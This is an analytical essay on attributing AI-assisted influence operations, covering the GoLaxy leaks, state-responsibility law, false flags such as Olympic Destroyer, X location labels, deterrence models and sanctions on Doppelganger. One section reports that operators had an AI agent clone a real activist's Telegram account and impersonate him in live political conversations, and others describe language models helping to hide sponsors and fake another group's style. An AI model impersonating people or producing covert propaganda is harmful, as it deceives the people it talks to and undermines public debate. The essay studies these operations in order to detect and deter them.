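Insider documents can fill gaps in account records, and 399 pages from the Chinese company GoLaxy are among the most detailed about AI and propaganda. Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University made them public in 2025. Benson says in the podcast *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) that a disgruntled employee had leaked them.

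The papers show that, besides profiling users and tailoring messages to them, GoLaxy wanted fake personas that platforms would struggle to detect. An outsider could not have learned the purpose of such a system from finished posts. The papers also reveal interest in particular people, and GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*.

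GoLaxy's origins connect it to the Chinese state. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that it was a spin-off from an institute of the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. That connection does not show that the government ordered GoLaxy's campaigns, and Defense One (2025) noted that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control.

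The documents list intelligence agencies among GoLaxy's clients, but Benson and Goldstein (2026) write in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that the company "claims" to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military. Their caution makes sense because some of the documents look like sales presentations, and a firm seeking government contracts gains by boasting of government clients. Benson says it was hard to tell whether the documents overstated the connection.

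It is also unclear how much of the system GoLaxy used. The AI Incident Database (2025) lists three alleged activities:

- In 2020 GoLaxy tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong during opposition to the new national security law.
- In 2022 and 2023 it praised China's Zero Covid policy through purportedly fake Facebook accounts.
- Before Taiwan's January 2024 election it recommended messages to weaken the governing party.

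Only the Facebook campaign clearly involves covert posting, since tracking accounts is surveillance and a client may ignore a recommendation. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) says that the campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan were "apparently deployed", while Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found no compelling evidence of one in action. Taiwan's governing party won, but this doesn't show that there was no interference, since the party might have won by more without it.

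GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents, which were not yet public. Vanderbilt's researchers have since released them, so others can now look for the missing evidence. Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, suggests in the podcast that a hashtag the operators claim as their own can connect internal documents to real posts. OpenAI found such a match in the case of the Chinese law enforcement user, but DiResta could not recall a viral moment that anyone had traced to a Chinese network in this way.

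### When conduct counts as a state's own

Whether a state is responsible for an operation under international law is a narrower question than who was behind it. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the actions of its own organs, including provincial governments. If the propagandists are officials acting in their official capacity, nobody has to prove that a superior controlled them.

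Under Article 8, private operators' conduct counts as a state's if they were "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state when they carried it out. Sympathy or tolerance is not enough, though a state that tolerates an operation may breach some other duty.

Courts have disagreed about how much control is necessary. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that abuses by the contras were not American acts, even though the United States had financed, trained and armed these rebels and helped them with planning and choosing targets. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had **effective control** of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct in supporting the rebels.

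The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, **overall control**, in *Tadić* (1999). A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it equips or finances the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity. It need not direct each operation. For a lone individual or a disorganised group, the tribunal still required the state to have given specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards.

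The International Court of Justice rejected the "overall control" test for state responsibility in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007). It required the state to have given instructions or exercised effective control for each operation, not just over the group's activities in general. Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb forces that carried out the Srebrenica massacre, but the court did not attribute the massacre to Serbia. It did find that Serbia had failed in its separate duty to prevent genocide.

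OpenAI's data centre case is a useful test, because the likely operator was a private contractor and the likely clients were organs of the Chinese state:

| Test | What investigators would need to show | What OpenAI's published account supports |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A provincial office told the company to run this campaign | Likely government clients, but no order for the data centre posts |
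| Effective control | Officials directed the campaign while it ran, for example by choosing targets and approving posts | Work reports about tactics, but no sign of officials' decisions |
| Overall control | Officials financed the company and helped to plan its operations more generally | A likely commercial relationship, but nothing about joint planning |

This evidence meets none of the three tests. A contract that specified the campaign could be enough to meet the first, even if the company worked without supervision. A bank transfer marked "public opinion services" would not meet it, though it might convince most readers that the province was the sponsor. Overall control is a poor fit in any case, because the tribunal designed it for armed groups, and a company with several customers can refuse a job.

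Investigators often treat payment as the best proof of sponsorship. But under the International Court of Justice's *Nicaragua* judgment, even generous funding is not enough by itself to attribute an operator's conduct to a state. An analyst can therefore be right to name a government as the sponsor even if a court would not attribute the posts to it.

### Fewer people who could talk

Staff have been some of the best sources on sponsors. Ephrem Yalike, a Central African journalist, worked for Politology's propagandists for two and a half years before he fled the country. He described intermediaries and cash payments in Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*. He earned $50 per article. A language model could now write those articles for almost nothing, and an operation that used one instead of hiring writers would have fewer people who could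 tell the press about its sponsor.

The risk of a leak depends on how many people know the secret. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of exposing it in a year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of 2%, cutting the staff has these effects:

| What leaks within a year | 80 staff, 5 of whom know the sponsor | 3 staff, 2 of whom know the sponsor |
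|---|---|---|
| The operation's existence | 80% | 6% |
| The sponsor's identity | 10% | 4% |

AI greatly reduces the chance that someone exposes the operation, but it reduces the chance that someone exposes the sponsor much less in absolute terms, because the people it replaces are mostly writers and translators, who seldom know who the client is. The sponsor still has to give somebody instructions and, usually, money. Employees do not decide independently whether to inform, though, and unpaid wages could turn a whole office into informants at once.

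Operators also still need people outside their team for some of the work. Politology had a budget of about $750,000 a month in 2024 and often spent more than $300,000 of it on placing articles. Even when a model writes an article, somebody has to pay an editor to run it. The UAE operation needed two people to read its testimony aloud.

A small team may also keep more of its secrets in one place, because a single operator has to hold most of the knowledge that a large organisation can divide among departments. The UAE operator's standing instructions, in a file that the AI used across hundreds of sessions, named the intended recipients. The hack of Dougan's devices exposed both his methods and his funding.

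Operators are learning to leave less evidence. After the first leak, Politology's managers told staff to remove names and other sensitive details from prompts, separated departments from one another and decided to run AI models on the company's own hardware, according to INPACT's *Breached* (2026). These measures would deprive AI companies of the kind of records that helped expose the Bangui operation. INPACT learned about them from a second leak, which included the company's security memos.

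Smaller teams could also make state responsibility harder to establish in law. The overall control test applies only to organised groups, so even a court that accepted this looser test would need proof that the state gave a lone operator specific instructions or publicly approved the operator's conduct afterwards. If the instructions were spoken, or sent in messages that both sides deleted, investigators might know who ran the accounts and still have no evidence that a state was responsible.

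## False flags and mistaken attributions

Investigators and the public can blame the wrong party for several reasons. In a false flag, an operator plants evidence so that investigators will accuse someone else. In an honest error, an analyst misreads genuine evidence. Sometimes a politician, ministry or commentator names a culprit without doing any analysis. Better forensic work can expose planted evidence, but it won't stop officials from making accusations without consulting it.

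### How imitation weakens a clue

A rare trait is usually strong evidence of who ran an operation, but an impostor copies such traits on purpose. If an impostor would display the trait as often as the real actor, the likelihood ratio between the two is 1, and the trait doesn't help distinguish them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a trait appears in 90% of actor A's operations and in one in 1,000 operations by people who aren't imitating A. Imitators also plant it 90% of the time. Investigators start with a 20% chance that A is responsible. Their conclusion depends on how many of the other suspects' operations imitate A:

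| Share of others' operations that imitate A | Likelihood ratio | Probability that A is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 99.6% |
| 5% | 20 | 83% |
| 25% | 4 | 50% |
| All | 1 | 20% |

A rarer trait would barely help. Even if only A and its imitators showed it, the ratio in the 5% row would still be about 20. To be more certain, investigators need a trait that imitators can't copy or don't know about.

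Language models make linguistic traits easy to copy. An operator can ask for English without articles, or for posts in the style of another group. Anyone who has read about the phrase "the Svetofor coalition" could plant it.

### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, attackers used the Olympic Destroyer malware against the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Within days, researchers found features that pointed to hackers in China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. The most striking clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group.

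The clue was a Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools write into most Windows programs. It lists the tools that built the program and how many files each produced. The part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files had exactly the same header as an earlier Lazarus program. Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header*, from the research site of the security company Kaspersky, explains how analysts checked it:

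1. They decoded the header, which described a program built from three source files with Visual Studio 6, a toolset from the 1990s.
2. They compared this description with the program itself. It referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.
3. They built a near-identical program with Visual Studio 2010 and got a completely different header.

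Someone had therefore copied the header from Lazarus. The analysts also found a second version of the wiper with a genuine header. If its timestamp is accurate, the attackers built this version less than two hours after the attack on the Games' hotels, and they probably forgot to forge the header in their hurry.

The program doesn't need the header to run, so it was easy to replace with a forged one. The compiler's traces are spread throughout the working code. To make those match, the attackers would have had to rebuild the program with the old tools, which is possible but takes more work and knowledge. Similarly, an influence operation can copy another group's slogans in minutes, but reproducing years of that group's server and payment history is much harder.

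Exposing the forgery did not identify the attacker. Recorded Future's analysts suspected that the mixture of borrowed code was meant to confuse them, and their report, *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*, named nobody. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's GRU over this and other attacks.

Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible" (The Japan Times, 2018). The case supports a milder conclusion, because his colleagues noticed the matching header on 13 February, thought it "too good to be true", and tested it before deciding whether to blame Lazarus. However, investigators know only about the false flags they detect, so the case doesn't show how often others succeed.

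### A model that posed as an activist

In the operation that Anthropic linked to the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the political front of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), operators used an AI agent to impersonate a real activist. They had the agent clone his Telegram account and read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style, then told it in Persian that it was now him. The agent held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

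Anthropic published no measurement of how closely the agent matched the activist's writing. If the match was close, a stylometric test would have attributed the messages to him. A large public archive of someone's writing normally helps stylometry, but it also gives an impostor more to copy. Investigators would have to check which devices and networks sent the messages, or ask the activist.

The operators seem to have impersonated the activist to gain his contacts' trust, not to make investigators blame him, so this was not a false flag. Someone who did want to frame him could use the same technique.

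### Has anyone used AI to frame another state?

At least one documented false flag has used AI, although it was a simple one. In a 2024 video, "Olesya", speaking English with a Slavic accent, described working for a troll farm in Kyiv that targeted the American election (The New York Times' *Russian Disinformation Videos Smear Biden Ahead of U.S. Election* (2024)). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 727*, she claimed the work was meant to help President Biden. US intelligence confirmed that the voice was AI-generated, and the database attributes the video to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that Dougan allegedly designed.

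Olesya confessed to an operation that did not exist. A more ambitious false flag would be a real operation in which AI imitated another state's language habits, working hours and methods to mislead investigators. No such case appears to be public. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because investigators would have attributed a successful attempt to the state it framed.

Political operatives have tried false flags without generative AI. Gizmodo reported that during Alabama's 2017 Senate election, opponents of the Republican candidate Roy Moore ran what their internal report called "an elaborate 'false flag' operation" that planted the idea that a Russian botnet was promoting him. One participant, Jonathon Morgan of the security company New Knowledge, said he did not recall a botnet being used and described the project as a small experiment. The New York Times judged it likely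 too small to have significantly affected the race.

### The bots that had not gone silent

Many false attributions arise without forged evidence. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex. People on X soon claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian accounts among supporters of Germany's AfD party, Donald Trump and the British party Reform UK. DiResta (2026) points out in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also promoted the theory.

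Most people cited a genuine chart from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, that showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that this traffic comes mostly from the crawler that reads web pages for Yandex's search engine. The confusion arose partly because "bot" has more than one meaning. Cloudflare was counting automated visits to websites, while a social bot imitates a person on a social network, as Holnburger (2026) explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*. One version of the chart, viewed 674,000 times, had Reform UK's logo beside it but no data about the party.

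Graphika found that 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts on Sunday 11 October, 4% fewer than the previous Sunday. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. These communities, supposedly full of bots, had not lost their active accounts or heaviest posters. Graphika saw the clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces.

A sudden collapse in posting would have suggested that some accounts depended on a Russian data centre, because voters in Germany have no reason to stop posting when one goes offline. Graphika's test rules out a collapse but not a small loss. If 20 ordinary accounts out of about a thousand had gone quiet, normal variation would have hidden the change. LetsData, a disinformation monitor, ran a more direct test by following networks already linked to Russia, and found that they kept their weekly rhythm (Vivdych,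 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*).

### The dispute over Hamilton 68

From August 2017 to December 2018, the Alliance for Securing Democracy hosted Hamilton 68, a public dashboard of the hashtags and links that 600 Twitter accounts shared. The developers picked the accounts from three networks: openly pro-Russian users, users who spread disinformation in step with Russian state media, and apparent bots that amplified Russian themes. The alliance's paper *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* acknowledges that Russia did not directly control all the accounts and that some users might not know they were part of a pro-Russian network.

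Journalists and politicians often repeated that claim about a cluster as if it were about the cluster's operators, and attributed popular hashtags to "Russian bots".

The Alliance kept the list secret, but Twitter's staff reconstructed it from the dashboard's requests for data. After reading the staff's emails in January 2023, the journalist Matt Taibbi, according to InfluenceWatch, called the project "a scam" that had taken "mostly real, mostly American accounts" and presented their conversations as Russian scheming. The Alliance replied that its method would naturally include some genuine Americans and that it had repeatedly corrected people who misread the data.

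Both sides could be right about who was on the list, because real Americans can share Russian state media's stories. But the Alliance advertised the dashboard as a way to track Russian influence operations, which invited people to assume that Russia ran the accounts. The dashboard's developers estimated that the list was at least 98% accurate, by which they meant that the accounts were relevant to the network, not that Russia ran them. They also wrote that they had manually reviewed the final list, but the Alliance later said the team had not individually reviewed or verified every account.

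Morgan, from the Alabama project, had helped develop the techniques for choosing the accounts. That gave critics another reason for distrust, but it is not evidence that the list was wrong. Outsiders could have settled much of the argument by examining the accounts, but the Alliance withheld the names because up to 12 might be mistakes and because users who knew they were listed would change their behaviour.

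### Location labels on X

In November 2025, X began displaying the country or region where it believes each account operates. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) describes a pro-Trump account with more than 50,000 followers that appeared to be in Nigeria and an account named @American that appeared to be in Pakistan. Such labels can expose a false persona, but they don't identify a sponsor. Axios noted that the owners might simply want a share of X's advertising revenue, and Fortune (2025) found no evidence of links to foreign states.

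The labels can also be wrong. Israel's foreign ministry cited one to accuse Motasem Dalloul, a journalist in Gaza, of reporting from Poland. According to Soch Fact Check, which concluded that the accusation was false, Dalloul posted a video of himself among Gaza's ruins and said he used a SIM card from a Polish-owned company. Many people in Gaza rely on donated SIM cards, some of which route their connections through Europe (Middle East Eye's *Gaza journalist falsely accused of 'fake reporting' by Israel* (2025)). A European label is therefore weak evidence that someone who claims to report from Gaza is actually in Europe.

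*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X's location label contradicted the claim for half of them. That half posted more about scams and cryptocurrency than the others but showed no distinctive partisan leaning. The most common labels included Nigeria, Canada and the United Kingdom, and only one account was labelled "Russian Federation". VPNs could hide some Russian operators, but the results suggest that commercial fraud is at least as good a first guess as foreign propaganda.

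After X introduced the labels, posting by the mismatched accounts fell 13.1% relative to other accounts. The drop was largest among accounts in Africa and Asia, where an innocent move from the United States is less likely to explain the mismatch. The label is therefore informative on average, though it can be badly wrong about an individual. Chuai and colleagues recommend treating a mismatch as a sign of risk, not as grounds for punishment.

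### Misinformation about disinformation

Thomas (2024) argues in *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation* that AI will make false accusations more common. She reasons that AI makes operations harder to identify and attribute, that people fill the resulting uncertainty with what they already believe, and that journalists and experts gain more from a quick answer than from admitting they don't know.

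Her main example is from Australia. On 19 August 2024, at least 37 X accounts posted similar messages in support of Linda Reynolds, a former defence minister who was pursuing a defamation case. Hardly anyone saw the original posts, but screenshots reached hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom assumed that Reynolds had paid for bots. News outlets then suggested that a foreign state was involved, and Reynolds's lawyer told the court that a foreign state might be targeting her.

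Thomas found that the accounts commented on news in Australia, Canada and the United States, took both sides in party politics, and followed many cryptocurrency and marketing accounts. She thinks their owners probably wanted to sell them as fake followers. Her explanation fits the evidence better than a foreign attack on Reynolds, though Thomas did not identify the owners either.

One case can't show that false accusations are becoming more common, and the Yandex rumour spread without AI-written posts. Thomas's mechanism is still plausible. Text generators let spammers comment on politics at almost no cost, so readers will see more accounts that look like political operations but are really businesses.

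These mistakes harm the people accused. Reynolds had to deny hiring bots during a court case. Dalloul faced mass accusations that he was lying about a war in which Israeli attacks had killed his wife and three of his children, and some users posted fake images of him in Poland. An ordinary user has fewer ways to reply than a senator or a journalist, and can't easily prove that they aren't being paid.

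False accusations also let politicians dismiss whole groups. X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, but only about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. Politicians turned this into a claim that 200,000 Chinese accounts were manufacturing opposition to data centres, according to DiResta in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. Many Americans really are worried about electricity prices, and their opponents can use the inflated number as an excuse not to answer them.

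Staying silent can also do harm, because a real operation can continue while investigators wait for certainty. They can reduce the harm by making the narrowest useful claim. A platform can remove accounts for using false identities without calling their owners foreign agents. If it has made a mistake, it can restore the accounts more easily than it could repair the reputations of people it had wrongly accused.

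### Remedies that reveal methods, and remedies that don't

Independent researchers can catch errors if they have the data. From 2019 to 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, which DiResta helped to run, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations. Platforms often shared their data with outside researchers, who found evidence that sometimes supported the platform's description and sometimes didn't. The observatory has since closed. EU law gives researchers a right to request data from large platforms, but Holnburger reports that the application process is slow and that platforms often refuse requests.

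Published indicators, such as account names, domains and file identifiers, help outsiders check a claim. Kaspersky published the identifiers of both versions of the Olympic Destroyer wiper, so anyone with the files could repeat the comparison. The disclosure also showed future forgers that they needed to match a file's header to its code. Kaspersky's Kamluk declined to disclose other traits his team had found (Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*).

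Investigators can state alternative explanations and correct mistakes without revealing their methods. America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026) rated the Yandex claim's credibility as low within about a day of its spread and listed the evidence that would raise the rating, such as independent data showing a fall in posts. X could let users contest a wrong location, as Chuai and colleagues recommend. News outlets could correct a false accusation as prominently as they reported it.

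Investigators can more easily justify keeping secret how they found a network than which accounts were in it. Once a platform has banned the accounts, the operators know which ones it found, so they learn little from a published list. But publishing the list exposes any innocent people on it, which is a good reason to let outside researchers check the names first.

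## How much certainty deterrence needs

Governments often name the people behind an influence operation hoping to discourage the next one. Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by changing what they expect to gain or lose. How certain a government must be about who is responsible depends on how it tries to deter, and sometimes it doesn't need to know.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment threatens an actor with penalties such as sanctions or criminal charges. It requires identifying the culprit, because a government can't freeze the assets of someone it hasn't identified. Deterrence by denial makes an operation so unlikely to succeed that it isn't worth the effort. This may require only detection, since a platform can remove fake accounts without knowing whether they belong to an intelligence service or a marketing company.

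Colley (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Counter-FIMI*, a review for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. Tactical measures limit the spread of content, while strategic measures, such as sanctions and law enforcement, target the people who produce it.

Denial gets harder as operations get cheaper. Suppose a campaign costs its sponsor K and is worth V if it reaches its audience, and platforms stop a share d of such campaigns in time. The campaign is worth running only if (1 − d)V > K. With V = 3 and K = 1, platforms have to stop more than two-thirds of campaigns to make them unprofitable. If AI cuts the cost to 0.2, they have to stop more than 93%. A platform that loosens its detectors to reach that figure will also remove more real users.

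### When a threat of punishment works

The argument for punishment has three premises:

1. The actor expects investigators to identify it.
2. It expects to pay a price as a result.
3. The operation is worth less to it than the price it expects to pay.

Investigators' abilities deter an actor only if the actor knows about them. A sponsor that thinks language models have made its operators untraceable will go ahead even if investigators can trace them.

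Identifying an attacker also doesn't guarantee a penalty. *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, which uses Russia's interference in the 2016 US election as a case study, argues that governments must also judge how culpable the attacker is. The indirect effects of cyberattacks make culpability hard to judge, yet retaliation has to be timely, clear and proportionate to deter anyone.

The value of an operation depends on what each party wants from it. A ministry may want to change an election result, while its contractor may only want to secure next year's budget.

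Even if all three premises are true, the threat can fail, because an actor has little reason to hold back if it expects punishment either way. Let G be the actor's gain from the operation and P the penalty. Let q be its chance of punishment if it is guilty, and f its chance of punishment if it is innocent. An actor who runs the operation can expect G − qP. One who refrains gains nothing and may still suffer a mistaken punishment, so it can expect −fP. Refraining is better if −fP > G − qP, which rearranges to:

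**(q − f)P > G**

Suppose q = 0.4, P = 5 and G = 1. If f = 0.1, the left side is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than the gain, so the threat deters. If f = 0.25, the left side is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, which is less than the gain, so the threat fails. Investigators catch the guilty equally often in both cases, but in the second they accuse the innocent so often that being innocent offers little protection. Careless accusations against a country are unfair, and they can also weaken deterrence.

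### When to punish on uncertain evidence

A government that suspects someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act. Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty, B the benefit of punishing a guilty suspect, and C the cost of punishing an innocent one. On average, punishment brings a benefit of pB and a cost of (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)C, or:

**p > C / (B + C)**

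If punishing an innocent suspect does four times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good, the government should require a probability of guilt above 80%. If it does 19 times as much harm, the threshold is 95%. For a mild and reversible measure, where the harm is half the size of the benefit, the threshold is 33%.

Losing language mistakes as a clue matters when it lowers the probability of guilt below a government's threshold for acting. In the earlier invented case of actor A, three clues gave a 98% probability of guilt, and removing the language mistakes left 91%. A government with an 80% threshold would act in either case, but one with a 95% threshold would act only if it had the language mistakes. By removing such mistakes, AI may therefore prevent severe punishments while leaving milder ones possible.

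A stricter threshold reduces both q and f, so it can strengthen or weaken deterrence. Suppose investigators find strong evidence against 20% of guilty suspects and 1% of innocent ones. The best they find is moderate evidence against 30% of the guilty and 9% of the innocent, and weak evidence against 20% of the guilty and 45% of the innocent. They find nothing against the rest. With P = 5 and G = 1 as before, the government's options are:

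| Evidence required | q | f | (q − f)P | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | No |
| At least moderate | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.95 | No |

Refusing to act on weak evidence helps deterrence because it spares many more innocent suspects than guilty ones, but demanding strong evidence lets too many of the guilty escape. A government that demanded it anyway would need a penalty above about 5.3 to deter the same actor. It might have good reason to do so, since the rule that deters best in this example punishes one innocent suspect in ten.

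### Hiding behind a more obvious suspect

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) combines the attacker's and defender's decisions in one model. There is one defender and one or more potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to strike. The defender sees imperfect evidence, so it may miss an attack, perceive one that never happened or suspect the wrong attacker. It punishes anyone whose probability of guilt exceeds its threshold. An attacker is deterred under the same condition as above, with P set to 1 and f as the chance of punishment when nobody has attacked.

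The main result is that attackers can hide behind one another. If two actors run equal numbers of operations and the evidence can't distinguish between them, each is 50% likely to have run any given operation. If one triples its output, the probability for the other falls to 25%. The defender becomes less willing to punish the quieter actor, which now has a reason to run more operations. Baliga and colleagues therefore warn the United States against focusing only on Russia and China. Language models could make the problem worse, because operations that use the same models may be harder to tell apart.

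In the model, fewer false alarms always improve deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender always identifies those attackers correctly. Other improvements can backfire. In one example, the United States sometimes sees apparent attacks from North Korean servers, some of which are false alarms. North Korea attacks 25% of the time when it has the chance. American analysts then learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of its attacks. When they find it, the United States is certain who attacked and always retaliates. When they don't, a false alarm seems more likely than before, so the United States retaliates one-third of the time instead of two-thirds. North Korea responds by attacking 33% of the time.

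Something similar could happen with AI companies' records. If governments get used to seeing an operator's prompts, they may become reluctant to act against operators who ran a private model and left no such records.

Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender that decides case by case is too lenient, because punishment can no longer prevent an attack that has already happened. The defender does better by committing to a policy in advance, although the best policy isn't harsher in every case. In one example, commitment raises the chance of retaliation after strong evidence from 50% to 75%, but lowers it after middling evidence from 50% to zero. The defender should also concentrate on the adversaries it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

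Having a milder penalty available can weaken deterrence, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit may choose it over a harsher one. This is a reason to worry about public naming if governments use it instead of sanctions, but not if they would otherwise do nothing.

The model fits propaganda well in one respect, since many actors produce similar material and investigators confuse them. It fits less well where Baliga and colleagues assume that punishment always hurts and that the defender would always want to punish an attacker it could identify with certainty. They also treat an attack as a distinct event, but operators of fake accounts post every day, and hardly any single post would justify a response. They leave open whether a defender should reserve deterrence for the largest attacks and tolerate constant small ones.

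### When knowing the culprit changes nothing

In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) ask when a victim should publicly accuse an attacker. In their "blame game", only some attackers are vulnerable to blame, perhaps because their diplomatic position is delicate. Accusing a vulnerable attacker hurts it, but accusing any other attacker only makes the victim look weak.

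The victim may not know which kind of attacker it faces. Silence also has a cost, *n*, such as public anger at a government that does nothing. If B is now the benefit of blaming a vulnerable attacker and C the cost of blaming an invulnerable one, an uncertain victim should speak up when the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds:

**(C − n) / (B + C)**

With B = 1 and C = 4, the threshold is 80% if the harm from silence is 0 and 40% if it is 2. Here p is the probability that blame will hurt the attacker, whereas in the similar threshold for punishment earlier, it was the probability that the suspect is guilty. Public anger makes an accusation more attractive without adding any evidence.

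An invulnerable attacker attacks however much the victim knows. A vulnerable attacker who would gain 1 from the attack and lose 5 from blame holds back if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the victim knows enough to blame it. (This is the condition (q − f)P > G with f = 0.) Edwards and colleagues conclude that better attribution rarely deters anyone by itself. The victim has to reduce the attacker's gain or increase its loss, and if it can do neither, tolerating the attack may be rational. Their example is Syria, which did not immediately acknowledge Israel's destruction of a nuclear facility there, let alone blame Israel for it.

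This model suits cheap propaganda better because it allows for sponsors who don't mind exposure. Edwards and colleagues think Russia may have been such a sponsor in 2016, when President Obama doubted that public shaming would work on it. The model's main weakness is that it treats vulnerability to blame as fixed and all-or-nothing. In reality, an accusation that ruins a government's contractor may do the government itself little harm. The basic game also has no innocent suspects, since the victim decides whether to blame the attacker only after that attacker has struck.

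### Bigger attacks may be easier to attribute

Lindsay is more optimistic about serious attacks. In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), he argues that attribution gets easier as the stakes rise. Ambitious attacks are more complicated, so the attacker has more chances to make a mistake, and the victim is willing to spend more on finding and punishing the culprit. Minor attacks are common because few are worth that effort. In Edwards and colleagues' summary, he concludes that deterrence works for high-value targets, while denial and defence are a better investment for the rest.

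A fake comment is about as minor as an attack can be, so Lindsay's argument implies that investigators will leave most of them unattributed and unpunished. But over a campaign of several years, operators accumulate domains, payments and colleagues who might leak documents, even if each post is trivial. A cheap operation can therefore become easier to attribute the longer it runs, though AI weakens this effect by letting a smaller team run it.

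### Doppelganger under sanctions

Doppelganger, a Russian network of imitation news sites, aims to undermine support for Ukraine, according to the research group EU DisinfoLab. It is a useful test of deterrence because investigators know so much about who ran it. In 2024 an FBI agent testified that the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian public relations company, worked under the "direction and control" of the Russian presidential administration. According to OSW, a Polish research institute, US documents describe the administration's deputy head, Sergei Kiriyenko, as leading the effort.

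The EU imposed sanctions on seven Russians and five organisations in July 2023. EU DisinfoLab (2024) judged the following May that defenders had managed to "wound but not kill" the operation. US authorities seized some of its domains in September 2024, and in October Britain sanctioned SDA, its partner Structura and a third company (*U.K. Sanctions 3 Russian PR Firms, Senior Managers*, The Moscow Times, 2024).

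The operation continued despite all of this. Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions* counted 959 Doppelganger tweets between 3 November and 4 December 2024, about 30 a day. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, also found Doppelganger content still available on X and criticised the platform's inconsistent response. Without a comparable count from before the seizures, these findings can't show whether the operation had shrunk.

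*Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes several dozen leaked files from SDA's circle, which cover operations throughout 2025 and plans for 2026. The plans include "AI News", a project to produce hundreds of videos for French audiences. Many of the files have no clear author, so some of the plans may have come from the presidential administration rather than SDA.

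Deterrence failed here partly because enforcement was weak, and uncertainty about the culprit can't explain the failure. EU DisinfoLab (2026) lists the use of proxies, fragmented enforcement and limited platform transparency among the barriers to effective measures.

The design of the sanctions may be another part. Once SDA was under sanctions, it could expect them to continue whether or not it ran another campaign, so q and f were both close to 1 for that penalty, and (1 − 1)P is zero however large P is. Sanctions can deter a company that is already under them only if governments will lift them when it stops or add to them when it continues.

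Britain imposed more sanctions in May 2026, on 49 people who worked for SDA, including writers, translators and video makers. A translator who hopes to travel or work in Europe may be easier to deter than a Kremlin official, so the sanctions fit Baliga and colleagues' advice to concentrate on the adversaries who are easiest to deter. But SDA can replace a translator with a language model, so losing some of them may not harm it much.

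### What exposure did change

Exposure seems to have made SDA and its supervisors more secretive. According to Laine and colleagues, a senior presidential official, Sofia Zakharova, reacted to an earlier leak in 2024 by asking why the company had kept notes of closed meetings. In June 2025 someone updated her on disconnecting laptop webcams and microphones and switching to Russian-made VPNs. Politology's managers also tightened security after a leak. These precautions take time and may slow the work, but they also make the next attribution harder.

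The files also describe vandalism. In September 2025 a group left severed pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris, and a Serbian court later convicted three men. A planning document from May 2023, two months before the EU's sanctions, already proposed "cognitive strikes" and mass protests, so the vandalism does not show that sanctions pushed the operation towards harsher methods.

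Convicting the people who carry out such attacks may do little to deter those who plan them. The planners of a proposed attack on a Paris monument thought the perpetrators would probably be arrested, and accepted this. They wanted the perpetrators to believe they were working for a Ukrainian charity, so that they could not identify the real sponsor after their arrest.

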